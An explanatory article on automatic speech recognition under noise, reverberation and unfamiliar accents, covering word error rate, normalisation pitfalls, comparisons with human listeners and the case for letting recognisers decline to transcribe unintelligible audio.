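# Speech recognition under noise and unfamiliar accents, and the case for rejecting unrecognised speech

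## How a speech recogniser works and how its mistakes are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, called a recogniser, turns recorded speech into text. People use it to dictate messages, caption videos, transcribe meetings and give spoken instructions to phones, cars and bank assistants. On a clear recording of someone who talks like the speakers in its training data, a current system gets only a few words in a hundred wrong. The error rate rises when noise is strong relative to the voice, and often when the speaker has an accent or dialect that was rare in the training data. Many systems still return a fluent transcript in these cases, with no sign that it is wrong. One remedy is to have the recogniser return "I didn't understand" instead.

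### From waveform to frames

*Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) tested recognisers for a bank's voice assistant on 2,919 spoken questions. One speaker with a regional British accent asked, "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" (Tesco is a supermarket chain.) A microphone turns the question into a waveform, a long list of air-pressure values. Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, takes in 16,000 of these values for each second of audio. It was introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022).

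Whisper's software cuts the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. For each window, it measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands (128 in later versions). The bands follow the mel scale, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, which roughly matches how finely human hearing distinguishes pitch. The logarithms of these energies form a spectrogram, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Each 10-millisecond column is called a frame.

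The questions in the bank's test set last 4.73 seconds on average, or about 470 frames. The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) puts the average word in natural conversation at about 250 milliseconds, or 25 frames. The recogniser therefore has to turn a long sequence into a short one, and no frame is labelled to show where a word ends. A neural network called the encoder first turns the frames into a shorter series of vectors, each of which also carries information about the surrounding sound.

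### Sound and expectation

Every recogniser looks for the most probable text given the sound. Designs differ in how much they rely on the recording and how much on learned expectations about the text.

Older recognisers kept the two apart. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, describe a chain of separately trained parts: an acoustic model, a lexicon of pronunciations and a language model. For a recording $X$, such a system picks the word sequence $W$ that maximises

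$$P(X \mid W)\,P(W),$$

where the first factor measures how well the sound fits the words and the second how probable the words are as text. The lexicon is a closed list. If "Tesco" is missing from it, no recording, however clear, can produce "Tesco", and the output will consist of whichever listed words sound nearest.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) does without the word list. For every frame the network gives a probability to each letter and to a "blank". Merging repeated letters and then deleting blanks turns a path of frame labels into text, so the paths CC-A-TT and -C-A-T- both give CAT. The probability of a text $Y$ is the sum over all paths $\pi$ that reduce to it:

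$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{\pi \to Y} \prod_t P(\pi_t \mid X).$$

Each factor depends on the audio and on none of the letters already written. The output therefore stays close to the sound, and a misrecognised word often looks like a misspelling. Some expectation does get in, because the encoder has the whole recording as context and learned from transcribed speech. Engineers often add more by attaching an external language model and ranking candidates by

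$$\log P_{\text{acoustic}}(Y \mid X) + \alpha \log P_{\text{LM}}(Y).$$

A higher weight $\alpha$ gives text that is more plausible as English but less closely tied to the recording.

A transducer builds a modest language model into the recogniser. A second network, which Tabrej and colleagues call an internal language model, takes the letters written so far as its input, and a third combines its output with the encoder's. Each step produces either a letter or a blank, and a blank moves the process on to the next frame. A transducer suits live use because it can emit text before the recording ends.

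Encoder-decoder models such as Whisper go further. Their decoder writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each choice depends on the sound and on everything written before it:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}, X).$$

An early paper on such models, *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017), likened the encoder to the old acoustic model and the decoder to the old language model. But training shapes both together, so there is no longer a separate setting for adjusting the balance between them. Radford and colleagues describe Whisper's decoder as "an audio-conditional language model". During development, they found that Whisper wrote plausible but almost always incorrect guesses at speakers' names, which nothing in the audio supported, because many of the web transcripts in its training data include names. They removed this behaviour with a further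 round of training.

The newest design feeds audio into a language model that has already learned from large amounts of plain text. The larger model in the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) has an audio encoder with 300 million parameters and a language model with 1.7 billion. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a switch to a new language model, made to add linguistic and world knowledge. This model works from the audio and from a first draft by a CTC component. In the *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), each new token depends on the audio and on two inputs that are not part of the recording, a text prefix (expected vocabulary, a summary or earlier dialogue) and the tokens already generated.

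Strong expectations about which words are likely make a recogniser more accurate on average. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 60 systems on English, and the four most accurate all used a language model as decoder. The best CTC model came 23rd, although it ran about six times as fast as the leader. However, a language-model decoder can keep producing well-formed text when the audio contains little usable information, including whole sentences that nobody said.

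*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) orders nine models in the same way, by how explicit their language model is: CTC has none, Whisper has an implicit one, and the newest systems have an explicit one. This ordering reflects the models' design and does not measure how much any given transcript relied on the audio. The models also differ in their encoders and training data.

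### Counting errors

To score a transcript, a program lines it up with a reference, a correct transcript that usually comes from a person, using as few edits as possible. A wrong word is a substitution, a missing word a deletion and an extra word an insertion. With $S$, $D$ and $I$ for their numbers and $N$ for the number of words in the reference, the word error rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

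One recogniser in the bank test rendered the Tesco question as "Hi Monte Santesco last year". One alignment with the fewest edits is this:

| Spoken | How | much | have | I | spent | at | Tesco | last | year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Hi | – | – | – | – | Monte | Santesco | last | year |
| Error | S | D | D | D | D | S | S | | |

Three substitutions and four deletions in nine words give a word error rate of 7/9, or 78%. Another recogniser with a lower overall error rate transcribed the same audio word for word, so the recording contained enough information to identify every word.

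The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation over characters, and it is the usual choice for languages such as Mandarin that do not put spaces between words. For the Tesco question, the CER is 18 edits in 40 characters, including spaces, or 45%. This is lower than the word error rate partly because "Santesco" contains "tesco". That overlap doesn't help the bank's software, because the transcript still lacks the shop's name.

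WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. A recogniser that turns "stop" into "stop the music" makes two errors on a one-word utterance. The WER for a whole test set is usually the total number of errors divided by the total number of words, which hides how the errors are spread. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Word Error Rate* that a WER of 9% over eleven sentences of similar length may mean one wrong word in every eleven or one entire sentence missing. They streamed dictations to eleven current systems. Zoom's and OpenAI's systems had nearly the same WER on quiet speech, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered speech, Zoom's rose to 34.7% and OpenAI's to 8.8%, and almost all of the difference came from missing words. One person read all the dictations, so the exact figures may not apply to other voices.

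### Normalisation

Before counting errors, evaluators normalise the recogniser's output and the reference transcript, converting both to a common form so that "Year?" and "year" match. The normalisation rules can affect the score as much as the choice of recogniser. Radford and colleagues found that normalisation reduced word error rate (WER) by up to 50% on several datasets, usually because of a quirk in the reference, such as a space inside contractions.

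Normalisers also make mistakes. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, ran correct transcripts through Whisper's English normaliser, which many benchmarks follow closely. It changed "It's twelve twenty-five" in the reference to "it is 1225", but "It's 12:25" in the transcript to "it is 12 25", which counts as two errors in three words. "One hundred, two, one, one" became the single number 10211 in the reference but four separate words in the transcript, giving a WER of 400%.

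Number format can reverse a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper twice on European Parliament speeches, once with its default settings and once with a prompt that made it spell numbers out. The prompted version had a slightly lower error rate when scored against an English reference with spelled-out numbers, 8.38% against 8.46%. It had a higher error rate after they normalised the numbers in both the output and the reference, 8.36% against 7.87%. A gap of one or two percentage points between papers that use different normalisers is therefore weak evidence that one recogniser is better.

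No set of rules is neutral, because people disagree about what a correct transcript is. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, ask whether a transcriber should write "wanna" or "want to", and whether to keep "uh". The benchmark *AfriSwitch* (2026) leaves fillers out of its scoring because annotators write them down inconsistently. But a user may care about the differences that a normaliser removes. *Preference-ASR* (2026) describes someone who asks for "22nd" and gets it, but a standard normaliser then turns it into "twenty second". When Mansoor and colleagues also counted capitals and punctuation, error rates on quiet English rose from 3.9–13.6% to 8.8–22.8%.

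### Every word weighs the same

Every word left after normalisation counts equally in WER. If the rules keep fillers, a missing "um" counts as one error, the same as a missing "sixty". The Open ASR Leaderboard's rules strip fillers first, so a missing "um" isn't counted there. Haq and colleagues found recognisers that turned "60" into "sixteen" or "six", so that a question about 60 days of spending got a confident answer about 16 or 6 days. Each of these mistakes counts as a single substitution in WER. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) makes the same point about a missing negation, which may change the meaning of everything around it.

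Wei and Zhao (2026), in *KeyASRBench*, marked names, products and technical terms in ten hours of Chinese and English recordings and counted how many of those phrases seven systems lost or wrongly added. One sentence had a WER of only 1.69% even though "Claude Code" became "Cloud Code". Across the systems, ordinary error rates ranged from 5.31% to 12.91%, while error rates on the marked phrases ranged from 13.61% to 33.81%. Wei and Zhao had picked many of the clips because recognisers failed on them, which inflates the second range. On a separate half hour of recordings, chosen without regard to any system's errors, the error rate on marked phrases was still 10.65% to 27.31%.

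WER remains in use because nobody can say in general how much more an error in a name should count than one in a filler word, and the answer for subtitles would differ from the answer for a car. It works reasonably well for comparing whole systems. In the bank test, a language model turned each transcript into a request to the bank's software, and across recognisers WER was strongly correlated (−0.93) with the share of fully correct requests. The correlation is weaker for particular accents and conditions, and WER is a poor guide to whether any one request was correct.

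### Noise, accent and distribution shift

Researchers state the strength of noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}.$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB, the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech. Haq and colleagues tested across this range. To reach a chosen SNR, experimenters typically measure the power of a clean recording and add the amount of noise needed. Aksënova and colleagues note that this method leaves out the Lombard effect, the way people change their speech when they talk over noise.

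An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect also differs in words and grammar. Aksënova and colleagues give American examples of both. "Get" rhymes with "vet" in the North and with "fit" in the South, which is a difference of accent. The Southern "fixin' to" for "going to" and the African American English "She be working" are examples of dialect. The distinction matters for recogniser design because an unfamiliar accent makes it harder to match sounds to words, while an unfamiliar dialect also departs from the patterns of text the recogniser has learned. A strong language model could then "correct" a sentence that the speaker said exactly as intended.

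Noise and unfamiliar speech are both cases of distribution shift, a difference between the speech in a system's training data and the speech it processes in use. Loud noise can destroy information that no listener could recover, whereas an accent leaves the information intact for listeners who know the accent.

A shift can raise WER greatly. Ginjala and colleagues tested a CTC model that had learned to transcribe from 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of volunteer-read audiobooks. Its WER was 1.79% on other LibriSpeech recordings and 32.15% on short prompts that US speakers had recorded on mobile devices. The audiobook test also makes recognisers look better than they are. Jurafsky and Martin explain that its makers ran a recogniser over all the speakers and put those with the lower error rates into the "clean" half, where accents are closer to US English.

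Training on a broader range of speech helps a recogniser make fewer errors on other test sets. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper, which was trained more broadly, with a model trained on LibriSpeech. Both had a word error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean audiobook recordings, but across thirteen other test sets Whisper averaged 12.8% and the other model 29.3%. The researchers could not say how much of Whisper's advantage came from its encoder and how much from its decoder.

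### Scoring assumes an answer

This arithmetic assumes that the recogniser always returns a transcript. *AfriSwitch* builds the assumption into its scoring program, which replaces an empty transcript with a placeholder so that it counts as a full set of errors. This prevents a system from improving its score by skipping the hard clips. But it also means that a recogniser that returned no transcript for the Tesco question would have an error rate of 100%, which is worse than the 78% for "Hi Monte Santesco last year".

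Aksënova and colleagues recommend "reject sets" of noise, silence and speech in other languages, for which the correct output is no transcript. WER is undefined for these recordings because the reference contains no words, so $N$ is zero. Crediting a system for a justified refusal requires a score that measures both how much of the speech it transcribed and how often its transcripts were wrong.

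## How errors rise as noise grows

Refusing to transcribe is easiest to justify when a recording no longer contains the words. Background noise, an echoing room or an overloaded microphone can cause this. Droppo and Acero's handbook chapter *Environmental Robustness* defines the acoustic environment as everything that alters speech between the speaker's mouth and its digital form. A recogniser usually gets worse gradually as these disturbances grow, but some short ones make it fail suddenly.

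### What noise does to the spectrogram

Whisper and similar recognisers work from the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. The energies of speech and unrelated noise add up, on average. A band with speech energy $S$ and noise energy $N$ therefore appears in the spectrogram as roughly

$$\log(S+N) = \log S + \log\left(1 + \frac{N}{S}\right).$$

The last term is close to zero where the speech is much stronger than the noise. If a vowel is 20 dB above the noise, the noise raises its value by only 0.04 dB. Where the speech is much weaker, the sum is close to $\log N$, whatever the speaker said. A consonant 10 dB below the noise raises the value by only 0.4 dB over the noise alone, which the noise's random fluctuations easily hide. As the noise grows, the faint parts of the spectrogram disappear first, while the strong bands of the vowels still stand out.

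The SNR of a recording is an average, and vowels supply most of the speech power, so it doesn't show how much weaker some consonants are. The "f" in "fifty" or the "th" in "three" can be 20 dB weaker than the speech around it. In a recording with an SNR of 10 dB, a consonant that weak has an SNR of about −10 dB.

*A glimpsing model of speech perception in noise* tested the idea that listeners understand speech in noise from "glimpses", the patches of time and frequency where the background affects the speech least. A recogniser adapted to work from partial input identified consonants under twelve kinds of masking, and the study compared its results with those of human listeners. The share of the spectrogram that remained as glimpses predicted intelligibility well.

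The loss of weak sounds also affects some words more than others. *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) sped up Whisper by discarding part of the encoder's output, then examined sentences that only the full version had transcribed correctly. Most of the new errors were in articles and plural endings, which are short and low in energy. Noise had already weakened these sounds, and discarding output weakened them further. The decoder can often restore a missing "the" from the rest of the sentence, but context helps less when only a weak final consonant separates "can" from "can't".

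### Why the kind of noise matters

Noise from a fan or an engine changes little from frame to frame. It constantly masks weak sounds, but a recogniser can learn its pattern and discount it. Babble, the sound of many people talking at once, is harder to discount because its energy lies in the same frequency bands as the voice. *Improving Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Synthetic Visual Data Augmentation* (2026) added both kinds of background to test recordings at SNRs from 0 down to −20 dB. Babble caused more errors than technical and environmental noise, both for an audio-only model and for one that also used video of the speaker.

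A single competing talker pauses, which leaves more glimpses of the wanted voice, but the noise now consists of words. At 0 dB both voices are equally strong, so the recogniser can't use their levels to tell which one to follow. If it follows the wrong one, its WER can be very high even when it transcribes that person perfectly.

Reverberation smears each speech sound over the ones that follow, because the room returns delayed copies of the speech. A room's reverberation time, $RT_{60}$, is the time a sound takes to fall by 60 dB. In a very echoing room with an $RT_{60}$ of 1.6 seconds, a vowel has fallen by only about 9 dB after 250 milliseconds, the length of an average word, so it is still louder than a consonant 20 dB weaker than the original vowel. An SNR that compares the voice with background noise doesn't capture this, because the interfering sound is the voice itself.

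*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) measured the effect of reverberation on 1,600 recordings, each in a clean and a reverberant version. Reverberation raised WER by 15.5 percentage points for the smallest Whisper model, 7.4 for Whisper-small, 5.9 for Whisper-medium and 2.3 for Whisper-large-v3. Large-v3 had a WER of 29% even on the clean versions, far above its usual level, so the differences between the models are more informative than the error rates.

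Clipping happens when a sound is too loud for the recording equipment, which cuts off the peaks of the waveform. The flattened peaks create extra energy at multiples of the voice's frequencies, which appears in the spectrogram as if it were part of the speech. Clipping affects the loudest sounds first, mostly vowels, whereas noise hides the weakest first. An old-fashioned telephone line samples sound 8,000 times a second, so it can't carry anything above 4,000 Hz, where an "s" has much of its energy.

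Because these disturbances differ, a system that handles one well may do badly with another. Katkov, Liotta and Vietti, in *ASR Systems Under Acoustic Challenges*, found that a Conformer model (a common encoder design) handled white noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies, better than Whisper large-v3 did, while Whisper handled reverberation better. In their test, reverberation hurt every model by a similar amount however long it lasted. But they simulated it with a single delayed copy of the speech, which is much simpler than the dense reflections of a real room.

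A system that is more accurate than another on clean speech can be less accurate in noise. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether systems could tell positive spoken film reviews from negative ones. On clean audio, Gemini, which processes the sound directly, was 2.0 points more accurate than a pipeline that transcribed the review with Whisper and passed the text to a language model. With babble at 0 dB, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, which was 5.6 points below the pipeline's.

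### How researchers make noisy test audio

*Stride-k Subsampling* gives the formula for how much noise to add to a clean recording. If the speech has power $p_s$ (the average of its squared sample values), the noise needs the power

$$p_n = \frac{p_s}{10^{\text{SNR}/10}}.$$

That study generated its noise at exactly this power. A recording of real noise comes with a power of its own, $p_r$, so the experimenter multiplies every sample of it by

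$$g = \sqrt{\frac{p_n}{p_r}}$$

before adding it to the speech. Suppose the speech has a power of 0.010, the café recording has a power of 0.040 and the target is 5 dB. Then $10^{0.5}$ is 3.16, the noise needs a power of 0.010/3.16 = 0.00316, and $g$ is the square root of 0.00316/0.040, or 0.28. The experimenter turns the café down to 28% of its recorded amplitude and adds it to the speech.

One laboratory may average speech power over the whole clip, and another only over the time when the person talks. If half of the clip is silence, the first average is half the second, so the two laboratories' "5 dB" recordings will differ by 3 dB. Katkov and colleagues' earlier study added white noise of a fixed amplitude instead of setting an SNR, so a quiet speaker got a worse SNR than a loud one.

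Adding noise digitally keeps the words and the voice the same, so any change in the error rate comes from the noise. Comparisons without this control can be misleading. Mansoor and colleagues recorded some dictations in a quiet room and others, containing different messages, with a fan running. All eleven systems made fewer errors with the fan on. For Gemini's transcription service, the WER was 6.9% in the quiet room and 2.5% with the fan. The difference in messages, not the fan, explains the improvement, and Mansoor and colleagues warn that the fan recordings are not a test of noise.

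A more realistic test of noise used VOiCES, a collection of recorded speech played through a loudspeaker in a room and re-recorded with distant microphones. The test used 100 recordings in each of four conditions: clean, far from the microphone, far away with babble, and far away with a television on. This keeps the words fixed while adding the acoustics of a real room. It still leaves out the Lombard effect, in which people raise their voices over noise, because the speech is prerecorded.

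*Speech Robust Bench* (2024) was an early attempt to combine many disturbances in one standard test. It adds recorded noise from four collections at signal-to-noise ratios of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. It also simulates echo and the acoustics of real and artificial rooms, and includes digital distortions and deliberate attacks. Of the models tested, Whisper was the most robust on average. The benchmark's noise levels are mild by later standards. Even at 10 dB, the noisiest setting, the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and most recognition problems begin at lower ratios.

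### The error curve

In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026) returned to the subject with a proper SNR scale. They took English, Italian and German sentences read by volunteers from the Common Voice collection and added white noise or DEMAND recordings of an office, a café and traffic. They then tested several recognisers as released. Larger models generally coped better. Recognition was also more stable in Italian and German than in English, perhaps because spelling follows pronunciation more closely in those two languages. The earlier study had found a gap even without noise, with Whisper large-v3 having a WER of 11% in English and 6% in each of the other two.

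The figures in *ASR Under Noise* (2025) show the course of the curve in steps of 5 dB. The study trained Whisper models further on Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia, using either clean or noisy recordings. For one of the languages, the smallest model had these word error rates:

| SNR | Trained on clean speech | Trained on noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 60.4% | 65.1% |
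| 20 dB | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| 15 dB | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| 10 dB | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| 5 dB | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| 0 dB | 101.5% | 90.9% |
| −5 dB | 128.8% | 100.5% |
| −10 dB | 148.9% | 108.6% |
| −15 dB | 134.6% | 108.3% |
| −20 dB | 121.8% | 108.6% |

This is a weak model that gets most words wrong even without noise, and larger models lost less accuracy. Still, its error rate rises faster as the noise gets louder. For the model trained on clean speech, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 20 to 15 dB adds about 4 points to the error rate, while lowering it from 0 to −5 dB adds 27.

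The decibel scale explains much of this bend. In their earlier study, Katkov and colleagues found that WER rose almost in a straight line with the *amplitude* of white noise. Each step of 5 dB multiplies the noise amplitude by 1.78. If errors grow in proportion to amplitude, then

$$\text{WER} \approx \text{WER}_{\text{clean}} + k \cdot 10^{-\text{SNR}/20},$$

where $k$ depends on the recogniser and the noise. The part of the error rate that noise adds should then grow by a factor of 1.78 with each step. In the table this added part is 2.8 points at 20 dB, then 6.6, 11.8, 23.6, 41.0 and finally 68.4 at −5 dB. The factors between neighbouring steps run from 1.7 to 2.4. The fit is rough, and the two studies used different languages and models, but the rule gives a useful picture: the damage about doubles for every 6 dB of extra noise.

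The rule no longer holds once noise masks most of the speech. Below −5 dB the curve flattens, and from −10 to −20 dB the WER of the model trained on clean speech falls. This is probably because the model inserts fewer extra words once the noise covers everything, not because it recognises more.

At 0 dB and below, the model trained on clean speech had an error rate worse than the 100% an empty transcript would score. Refusing to transcribe these recordings would therefore have scored better, even under a rule that counts an empty transcript as a complete failure.

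A high error rate can mean either that the recogniser is poor or that noise has masked the words. To distinguish the two, Katkov and colleagues' 2026 study uses the idea of glimpses to calculate how much of the speech is still locally audible at each SNR. A better recogniser could help when a good part of the speech is audible and the transcript is still wrong, but when almost nothing is audible, only a new recording will help.

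### When short bursts of noise cause large errors

Noise can cause errors even when it doesn't cover any speech. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called WildASR entirely from recordings of real people. To test acoustic conditions, they used read sentences from the FLEURS collection and conversations from MagicData, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They altered every recording in five ways, each at a controlled strength, to measure the effect of each change separately.

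WildASR simulates reverberation in rooms with an $RT_{60}$ of 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds. For distant speech, it keeps the room the same and moves the microphone to 4, 8 or 16 metres. It also passes recordings through a landline codec and a mobile-phone codec, and simulates clipping by flattening the highest 40% of amplitude values. The fifth change, the "noise gap", inserts three or five pieces of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, between stretches of speech without removing any words. WildASR has no condition with noise underneath the speech, so it complements the curves above.

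The table shows error rates averaged over seven systems, including Whisper large-v3, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro. The English columns show word error rates, and the other two show character error rates.

| Change to the recording | English, read | English, conversation | Chinese, conversation | Japanese, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 19.9% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Reverberation | 9.5% | 31.9% | 25.7% | 45.3% |
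| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% | 23.1% | 33.7% |
| Landline codec | 10.4% | 20.5% | 16.9% | 29.1% |
| Mobile codec | 5.2% | 22.9% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Clipping | 15.6% | 30.6% | 37.3% | 52.0% |
| Noise gaps | 6.7% | 87.6% | 24.9% | 138.7% |

Noise gaps, which add an average of only 1.2 seconds of noise to a recording, were among the mildest changes on read English, but they were by far the worst on English conversation, where they raised the average error rate from 19.9% to 87.6%.

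Tay and colleagues point out that conversation is more variable and harder to recognise than reading, but they did not test what causes this contrast. Conversational style cannot be the whole explanation, because the same gaps raised errors only moderately in Chinese conversation. Invented text may be part of the explanation, since the Japanese error rate is above 100% and the systems must therefore have written a good deal of text that nobody spoke. This fits the earlier evidence that led to the test being included, which was that recognisers tend to invent text during long stretches without speech.

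A plausible explanation is that a gap makes it hard for the recogniser to determine whether the speaker has finished. In a read sentence, the words before the gap strongly suggest what comes next. Conversation is full of fragments and false starts, so the earlier words give less guidance, and the system may stop early or add words that nobody said. A few transcripts with long additions could then account for much of the average error rate. Writing a hundred extra words after a five-word remark adds as many errors as getting every word wrong in twenty such remarks.

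Averages over systems need the same caution. With a distant microphone, the WER of Deepgram's Nova 2 on read English rose from 6.0% to 71.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.6% to 6.5%. Nova 2 accounts for about four fifths of the average increase across the seven systems in that condition. With clipping, Nova 2 reached 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7.9%. Several of the systems now have newer versions, so the table is better evidence of how such failures look than of how the best current products perform.

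A model that did well on clean speech could still make many errors in noise. Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 3.8% on unaltered read speech across the four languages, but 61.2% on conversations with noise gaps. People transcribed most of the speech correctly, with an average error rate of 4.7% on samples from the whole benchmark, which also includes accents, children and very short remarks.

Tay and colleagues also examined how errors were distributed across individual recordings, running Qwen2-Audio on read English and Chinese speech with increasing reverberation. The overall error rate rose slowly, but the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of recordings exceed, rose much faster. Most transcripts remained usable while a growing minority became useless.

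They call the point where this upper curve starts to rise more steeply the "P90 elbow", and find it with a standard method for locating bends in curves. They suggest that developers use it to limit how much distortion a product accepts, or to decide when it should decline to transcribe. This is a better guide than the average, since a user of a voice assistant experiences one bad transcript at a time. But each elbow applies to only one model, one language and one kind of distortion. A phone would also have to estimate the room's reverberation to determine which side of the elbow it was on. And the error rate at the elbow may be well above or below what a given use can tolerate.

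### People and recognisers in the same noise

Lippmann (1997) found speech recognisers much less accurate than human listeners, even though recognisers had just reached vocabularies of more than 65,000 words and nearly real-time speed.

Recent comparisons put recognisers far closer to human listeners. Kim, Chernyak and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, tested four recognisers on noisy recordings of second-language speakers. Only Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native British listeners with Whisper and Meta's wav2vec 2.0, using pub noise and a static noise with the frequency profile of speech. According to the University of Zurich's account of the study, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*,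 Whisper large-v3 was more accurate than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the two were level. The sentences were presented without context, so neither the listeners nor the recognisers could guess much from what came before.

Audiologists' standard measure for such comparisons is the speech reception threshold, the SNR at which a listener recognises half of the words. A lower threshold is better. *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025) measured Whisper's threshold with sentences that clinics use to diagnose hearing loss. On unpredictable American English sentences, the largest Whisper model performed like a person with a mild hearing impairment.

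With German sentences, Whisper's threshold was 4.9 dB worse, so it could tolerate only about a third as much noise power. In reverberant rooms it was at least 5.9 dB worse than human listeners, a factor of about four in noise power. Part of that gap may be because people have two ears, which help them separate sounds from different directions, while Whisper takes in a single channel. Hoffner and colleagues also estimate from the language difference that the same model could do better than people with normal hearing on American English in a room without echo. The comparison therefore depends on the language, the sentences and the room.

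Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, tested Arabic sentences against the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. The listeners were 20 people with ordinary sight and hearing, 10 blind people, and 10 people with hearing loss who took off their hearing aids for the test. They could replay each sentence as often as they liked. The error rates were:

| | +10 dB | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
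|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind listeners | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Sighted listeners | 5% | 12% | 25% | 40% |
| Whisper | 6% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| TurboScribe | 8% | 18% | 35% | 50% |
| Listeners with hearing loss | 20% | 35% | 55% | 75% |

TurboScribe, a commercial service, had an error rate of 50% at −10 dB, so its speech reception threshold was roughly −10 dB. Linear interpolation puts the threshold for the listeners with hearing loss near −2.5 dB. Whisper's error rate stayed close to that of the sighted listeners throughout, and the difference was not statistically significant. These results should be treated with some caution because the paper's separate figures for commands and questions do not fit the totals. At −10 dB, Whisper's error rates are listed as 25% for commands and 20% for questions, which cannot average to the overall rate of 45%.

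Listeners and speech recognition systems with similar scores can make very different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that the content of Whisper's answers differed more from that of human answers as the noise grew. In Patman and Chodroff's study, listeners usually wrote down the part they had understood as a grammatical fragment. Whisper's output was also grammatical, but it tended to fill the gaps with completely wrong information. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish.

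Aldholmi's counts support the same conclusion. For sighted listeners, missing words came to 19%, wrong words to 12% and extra words to 6%. For Whisper, the figures were 7%, 18% and 19%. The listeners left out what they had not heard, which is a partial form of rejection, whereas Whisper put other words in its place. A reader can see that a fragment is incomplete or that gibberish is wrong, but a fluent sentence with invented words shows no sign of error.

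### Training on noisy speech and cleaning the audio

The most direct way to make a recogniser more robust is to train it on noisy speech. Developers mix noise into clean recordings by the method described above and keep the correct transcript as the target. The model then learns which features of the spectrogram remain despite the noise. Whisper's training data included much noisy speech without artificial mixing, because its 680,000 hours of audio came from a wide range of recordings on the web.

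*ASR Under Noise* reports that training on noisy speech reduced the small model's WER from 128.8% to 100.5% at −5 dB. The same training made the model slightly worse at 10 dB and above, and raised its WER on clean speech from 60.4% to 65.1%. The versions trained with and without noisy speech have the same WER somewhere between 5 and 10 dB. A small model has limited capacity, so learning to handle noise may make it worse at something else.

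The study also tried SpecAugment, a common technique that blanks out random strips of the spectrogram during training. For a model trained on clean recordings, the WER at 0 dB was 106.4% with SpecAugment and 101.5% without it. The technique may not have helped because it teaches a model to cope with missing information, while noise also adds misleading information.

Noise training can teach the model to rely more on the surrounding words, which lowers the average error rate, but it cannot recover a consonant that the noise has covered completely. It may also make the remaining errors harder to notice, because a guess based on context fits the sentence.

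The alternative is to clean the audio before it reaches the recogniser. A speech enhancement model takes in the noisy recording and returns an estimate of the voice alone. The result often sounds much better to people, but it can lose information the recogniser needs. The enhancer has only the noisy recording to work from, so it cannot add any information about what this speaker said. If it removes a faint "f" as noise, the recogniser cannot recover that sound from the cleaned audio.

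Enhancement leaves two kinds of error behind: remnants of the noise, and artefacts, which are distortions that the enhancer itself creates. The artefacts are the main reason why recognition suffers. A modern recogniser has met plenty of cafés and traffic in its training data but very few of the artefacts of a particular enhancer, so cleaning can replace a familiar problem with an unfamiliar one. A simple remedy is to mix some of the original recording back in:

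$$x_{\text{mixed}} = (1-w)\,x_{\text{enhanced}} + w\,x_{\text{noisy}}.$$

A larger weight $w$ brings back noise, but it also covers the artefacts and restores some of the sounds that the enhancer removed.

Whether speech enhancement reduces errors therefore depends on both the enhancer and the recogniser. It can help a recogniser trained on clean speech more than one that already copes with noise. Yang, Pandey and Wang (2026), in *Towards decoupling frontend enhancement and backend recognition in monaural robust ASR*, work on keeping the two parts separate, so that developers could improve one without retraining the other. Katkov and colleagues (2026) left enhancement out of their comparison to provide a baseline for measuring its effect. Speech that sounds better to people may not produce a better transcript, so the useful test is to compare the same recogniser's word error rate on the same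 recordings with and without the enhancer.

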